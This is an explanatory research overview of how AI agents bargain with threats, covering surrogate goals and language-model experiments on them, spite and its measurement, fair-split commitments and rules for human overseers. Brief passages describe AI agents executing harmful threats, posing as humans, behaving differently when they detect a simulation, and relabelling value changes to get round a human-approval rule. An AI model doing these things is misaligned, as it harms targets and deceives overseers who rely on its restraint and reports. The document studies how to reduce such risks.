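Copying one AI system across many users makes threateners more alike, which can remove the reason to threaten even if average readiness to carry out threats stays the same. If a tenth of threateners always carry out refused threats and the rest never do, bluffers can hide among the genuine threateners. If every threatener instead uses the same AI, which carries out one refused threat in ten, targets know that each threat has only a 10% chance of execution, so they refuse. An AI that thinks ahead then has no reason to threaten, and no harm occurs.

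The disadvantage is that an update can change every copy at once. Suppose one system acts for 40% of threateners, and a new version turns out to carry out its threats even at a loss. Targets that still expect bluffs refuse to give in, and the share of encounters in which a threat is carried out jumps from zero to 40%. Once targets realise what has changed, they all give in, and threats are no longer carried out.

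Changes of this size have already happened in other dispositions. Affonso found that the best predictor of how much a model cooperated was the company that made it. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. But cooperation is a poor guide to punishment, as DeepSeek-R1's results showed, and in Affonso's games the models that cooperated more didn't demand less when bargaining. It is still a conjecture that readiness to carry out threats also varies by company and changes between versions.

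A target with access to the same AI system could also assess a threat more easily by running its own copy, refusing the copy's demand in a simulation, and seeing whether it carries out the threat. This test would be less useful if the threatener had given its copy secret instructions, or if the system behaved differently when it recognised a simulation.

Uncertainty about whether a person or an AI makes the final decision affects the target's beliefs more directly. Suppose a target expects people to carry out 43% of refused threats, as they did at Virginia Tech, but thinks an AI would carry out only 5%. It should give in if it is at least 75% sure that a person is in charge. An AI could then profit by posing as a person. If the target instead thinks machines are more likely to follow through, as British citizens did in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, a person could profit by posing as a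 machine.

The more dangerous mistake is for a target to assume that the AI will decide whether to carry out a threat when an angry user will. A target that has learned that an AI never carries out threats will refuse its demands without much thought. If the user can override the AI after a refusal, the target has misjudged the risk and may suffer a harm that it would have made concessions to avoid.

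## Ways to reduce the harm from executed threats

Targets would make fewer mistakes if they knew who would decide whether to carry out a threat, but some would still refuse when giving in would have been better. Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage in those cases. They are extra goals that a person gives an AI agent so that others can threaten something the person doesn't value.

### A harmless thing to threaten

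*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, she loses $100 either way, but burning the money does not harm Bob's business.

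In the threat game, a threatener who burns 2 instead of inflicting the harm reduces the combined loss from 32 to 2. How much this saves on average depends on how often threats fail. In the earlier population of bluffers, with 10% rigid threateners, targets lost an average of 3 per encounter, with 2.7 from executed threats and 0.3 from payments. If every threat moved to the surrogate goal, they would lose only the 0.3. With 40% rigid threateners, every target pays and nobody executes a threat, so a surrogate goal would save nothing and targets would still lose their payments to extortion.

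Alice has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal if both threats serve her equally well, so the Effective Altruism Foundation's edition of Clifton's agenda proposes making that goal slightly easier to threaten. Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burned money. One suggestion is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that might let Bob prove this without revealing whether his agent would give in.

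Bob must not exploit the arrangement. Once executed threats can't hurt him, he may be tempted to have his agent refuse every demand, and if Alice foresees this, she will go back to threatening him with adverts. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before anyone makes other bargaining commitments. The agent would then already care about the burned money when it decides what to demand, so it would have something to lose by demanding too much.

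### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat normal and surrogate threats alike. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The normal threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would do something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

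The researchers sampled 20 answers to each version to estimate how often a model gave in. They wanted it to give in to the burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the normal one, and tried four methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer the matching normal threats.
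- **Three steps:** the model first checked for a threat to burn money. If it found one, it rewrote the scenario with the matching normal threat in a separate conversation, then answered the rewritten scenario in another.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same procedure, with fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless to its user. So in the last step of the three-step method, the model sees only an ordinary threat.

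To look for side effects, the researchers also tested the model on 1,216 scenarios in which it could stop money from burning but the burning wasn't part of a threat. A well-implemented surrogate goal shouldn't change the model's decisions in these scenarios.

| Method | Match with the normal response to threats | Approximate change in decisions without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering directly | Much worse | Over 10 percentage points |
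| Prompt, reasoning first | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

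These results come from old models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and early 2024, and Oesterheld and colleagues did their fine-tuning in April 2024. The starting point was also partly artificial, because the researchers added detailed instructions on which threats to take seriously. They did this because in early trials some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to normal ones.

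The threats came from fixed texts, so no threatener had to choose between harming the target and burning money. The experiment shows that a target's agent can respond as if it had a surrogate goal, but not that a threatener would target that goal instead. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real business might answer hostile adverts with its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

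### Would a vengeful threatener accept the substitute?

A threatener that only wants leverage should accept a harmless substitute, but one that wants to hurt the target may not. The table shows what three threateners would get after a refusal in the threat game. One cares only about money and has deposited 3, which it forfeits unless it carries out whichever threat it made. Another gains 0.1 for each unit that Bob loses. The third gains 0.1 for each unit that Bob's agent counts as lost, and the agent counts the burned money as a loss of 30.

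| Threatener | Inflicts the harm | Burns its own money | Backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has deposited 3 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Wants to hurt the owner | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Wants to thwart the agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The threatener that wants to hurt Bob would carry out the normal threat but would never burn its own money, so its surrogate threat is empty and the agent can safely refuse it. Macé and colleagues use "spite" to mean a motive to frustrate what others want, which covers both wanting to hurt Bob and wanting to thwart his agent. Whether a surrogate goal deflects a spiteful threat therefore depends on whether the spite is aimed at Bob or at his agent.

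People sometimes give up their own money in protest. In de Melo and colleagues' experiments, responders rejected 31% of unfair offers in the impunity game, where rejecting harmed only themselves, compared with 68% in the ultimatum game. If threateners behaved the same way in the threat game, a target should give in to the normal threat, since 68% is well above the one-third threshold, but refuse the surrogate threat. The stakes were small and paid in lottery tickets, and nobody had made an explicit threat, but the results suggest that surrogate goals would work less well against human anger than against a calculated threat.

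A target could try to win over a mildly spiteful threatener by giving in to surrogate threats more often than to normal ones. Suppose the threatener can bind itself to carry out either threat and has a spite of 0.1, meaning it gains 0.1 for each unit the target loses. Suppose also that being paid is worth 11 to it, inflicting the harm is worth 1, and the target gives in to normal threats half the time. A normal threat is then worth 6 on average, and a surrogate threat is worth as much only if the target gives in to it about 62% of the time. If the threatener's spite is above 0.6, it would rather inflict the harm than be paid, so giving in more often won't win it over. The retaliating agents in the Diplomacy experiments had a spite of 1.

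DiGiovanni's agenda covers a wider family of methods called safe Pareto improvements, which change how parties bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. One is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if talks fail. In the earlier territorial dispute, war was worth 50 and 30 to the two countries, while a simulation with the same odds would give them 60 and 40 on average. A stubborn party can accept this method because neither side has to lower its demands or agree with the other about what is fair. A vengeful party has a reason to refuse, because a simulated war would not do the damage it wants.

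*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, including promises not to take certain actions. Suppose a threatener that always carries out its threats promises not to inflict a harm of 30 and threatens one of 12 instead. A target that understands this would still pay 10 to avoid losing 12, and a target that refused by mistake would lose 12 instead of 30. However, others can detect a broken promise only after the harm is done, so the promise may not restrain a threatener already willing to accept a loss in order to punish.

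### Committing to a fair split

Parties could also bind themselves to more reasonable demands. The Effective Altruism Foundation's edition describes a "careful commitment", in which an agent commits to carry out its threat only if the other side rejects a stated split.

Suppose A and B each hold 10 units of a resource, and each can threaten the usual harm unless the other hands over its 10. This is the earlier game of Chicken with 10 added to every payoff, so each ends up with −22 if both commit. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each averages about 6.9. Any split that gives each at least 7 is better for both. If each commits to punish only a refusal to split the resource evenly, both accept an even split and keep their 10.

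Now suppose A believes it deserves 12 because it did more of the work. Both sides would still prefer either split to the expected 6.9. But A has committed to carry out its threat unless it gets 12, and B has committed to do the same unless it gets 10. The demands add up to 22, which is 2 more than is available, so both sides carry out their threats. Each ends up with −22, and their combined total is 64 lower than if they had agreed on either split.

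The Foundation's edition acknowledges that the scheme can easily fail if the agents use different standards of fairness or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. It suggests committing to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, instead of a single split. The agents could also use Schelling's idea of leaving something to chance, and carry out their threats only with some probability. B gains 2 by holding out for 10, so A can make that unprofitable with slightly more than a one-in-15 chance of inflicting a loss of 30. If each side carried out its threat with a probability of 7%, each would lose about 2.2 on average in a clash instead of 32. This only works if the agents follow the random draw, and an agent that punishes everything it classes as unfair would not.

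A careful commitment also does not protect against a party that always demands everything. The careful side would carry out its threat and end up with −22, when giving in would have left it with 0. The case for careful commitments is so far theoretical, and no one yet knows whether people or AI agents would choose one over a plain threat.

Spite can also eliminate the settlements that such commitments rely on. The Foundation's edition cites Fey and Ramsay's result that, when neither side knows how strong the other is, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. This is because the settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as it could be. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and each might be strong enough to expect a 70% chance of winning. An even split satisfies both if war costs each of them at least 20. If each also loses 0.2 in satisfaction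 for every unit the other gets, war has to cost each of them at least 30.

### Measuring and removing spite

Macé and colleagues propose changes to training that would make spite less likely. Developers could select agents by their own scores instead of by their rank against rivals, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could filter vengeful behaviour out of human examples and tell the people who provide examples how to act in disputes. They could also search for situations in which an agent punishes spitefully, and penalise the agent for doing so.

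Such a search would help with threats that ordinary training leaves untested. In one of Macé and colleagues' examples, agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so the punishment never occurs during training, and training does not make it milder.

To remove spite, developers first need a way to tell it apart from useful punishment. Taylor's 2024 *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out plans for such tests at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Taylor distinguishes vengefulness from punitiveness, a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. An agent could be punitive without wanting to hurt anyone, for example because it follows a harsh rule. Taylor would attribute a preference to an agent only if it acts on that preference in a wide range of situations, including some unlike its training.

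Taylor also wanted to compare different tests of the same trait and check whether small changes in wording affected the results. Both precautions seem necessary, since the envy weights inferred from some models' ultimatum offers didn't predict how those models punished an uncooperative partner, and Teo found that renaming a sanction changed how models played. When the agenda was written, Maxime Riché was training models to act spitefully in simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma, or on behalf of a spiteful user, to see whether the spite spread to other settings. The agenda reports no results from these experiments.

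The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its focus from measuring traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness to steering how they develop. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats these traits as parts of personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Training a model on one trait may bring out others in the same bundle. By mid-2026, the researchers had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to the Center's *Summer Update 2026*.

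Inoculation prompting, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises, could help. Developers train a model with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction before using the model. The instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it generally. In a toy test, the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction was to speak Spanish. Once the instruction was removed, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals.

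A developer could apply this to bargaining by training a model on negotiations between people who sometimes take revenge, while instructing it to be vengeful. Once the instruction was removed, the model might keep the negotiators' skill without their vengefulness. This remains a proposal, because the tests that the Center summarises concern other traits. In those tests, prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring the unwanted trait back, so a user who told the finished agent to be ruthless might make it vengeful again. Researchers reduced this problem by training on clearly safe examples under a variety of ordinary prompts.

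### The cost of never punishing

Removing spite can leave an agent open to exploitation, because aggressors take from everyone if too few victims would retaliate. Macé and colleagues accept that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know what the AI prefers or may already have made their own commitments. But spite can't deter competitors who can't detect it, so removing it does the least harm when it gave the AI little protection.

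The developer's interests may also conflict with everyone else's. In the threat game, a disposition to carry out threats benefits the threatener if more than one in six targets recognise it. A developer that cared only about its own agent's earnings might therefore keep the disposition, even though the targets that failed to recognise it would suffer most of the harm.

An agent can deter others without being spiteful. If an aggressor would gain 10 by taking something, a guaranteed loss of 11 deters it as well as a 37% chance of losing 30, and does far less damage if the agent punishes the wrong party. The agent would still have to punish even when doing so brought it no later gain, so its developer would have to build this rule in. Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. If so, developers couldn't make an agent harder to exploit without also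 making it more dangerous in a dispute.

### Rules for the people in charge

An AI's restraint offers little protection if an angry overseer can overrule it. One remedy is to give overseers written guidance on how to seek a peaceful settlement in a crisis and when to use surrogate goals. DiGiovanni plans a checklist that people and AI systems could consult before making commitments that would rule out such methods later. Guidance can correct a mistake about the payoffs, but it may not sway people who already understand them, as responders who reject 2 out of 32 in an ultimatum game usually do.

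Rules on who may authorise a punishment can lower the execution rate without changing anyone's mind. In the earlier example, a calm AI under an angry person had an execution rate of about 33%. Suppose a second person with the same tendencies also has to agree, and the two decide independently. Together they would approve 64% of the AI's recommendations to punish instead of 80%, and order punishment in 9% of the cases where the AI doesn't recommend it instead of 30%. The execution rate would fall to about 12%. If shared anger always led them to the same decision, the rate would stay at 33%.

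The second person should therefore come from outside the dispute, although Henrich and colleagues found that uninvolved people are often willing to pay to punish too. It would also make sense to exclude whoever made the threat in public, because that person may lose face by backing down. A waiting period might help if people are acting out of anger, but probably not if they are acting on principle. These rules draw on experiments about related decisions, not on tests with people overseeing an AI's threats.

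Governments could also restrict binding commitments to do harm. Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let someone who makes a threat publicly ask to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. Courts could likewise refuse to enforce an AI's commitments to punish while still enforcing its promises to cooperate. Commitments built into an AI's code would be harder to control. Inspection could help, since a country that monitors its rival may notice an attempt to build a doomsday device. But it could also encourage such commitments, since a commitment is more useful to the party making it when others can see it.

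Some safety rules could block these remedies. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, the AI could no longer get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The exception would need narrow wording, because an AI might otherwise describe other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

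The Center has begun testing whether current models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such methods. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to look for clear failures ("SPI" stands for safe Pareto improvement). The work is at an early stage, and the Center says a staff shortage is holding it back.
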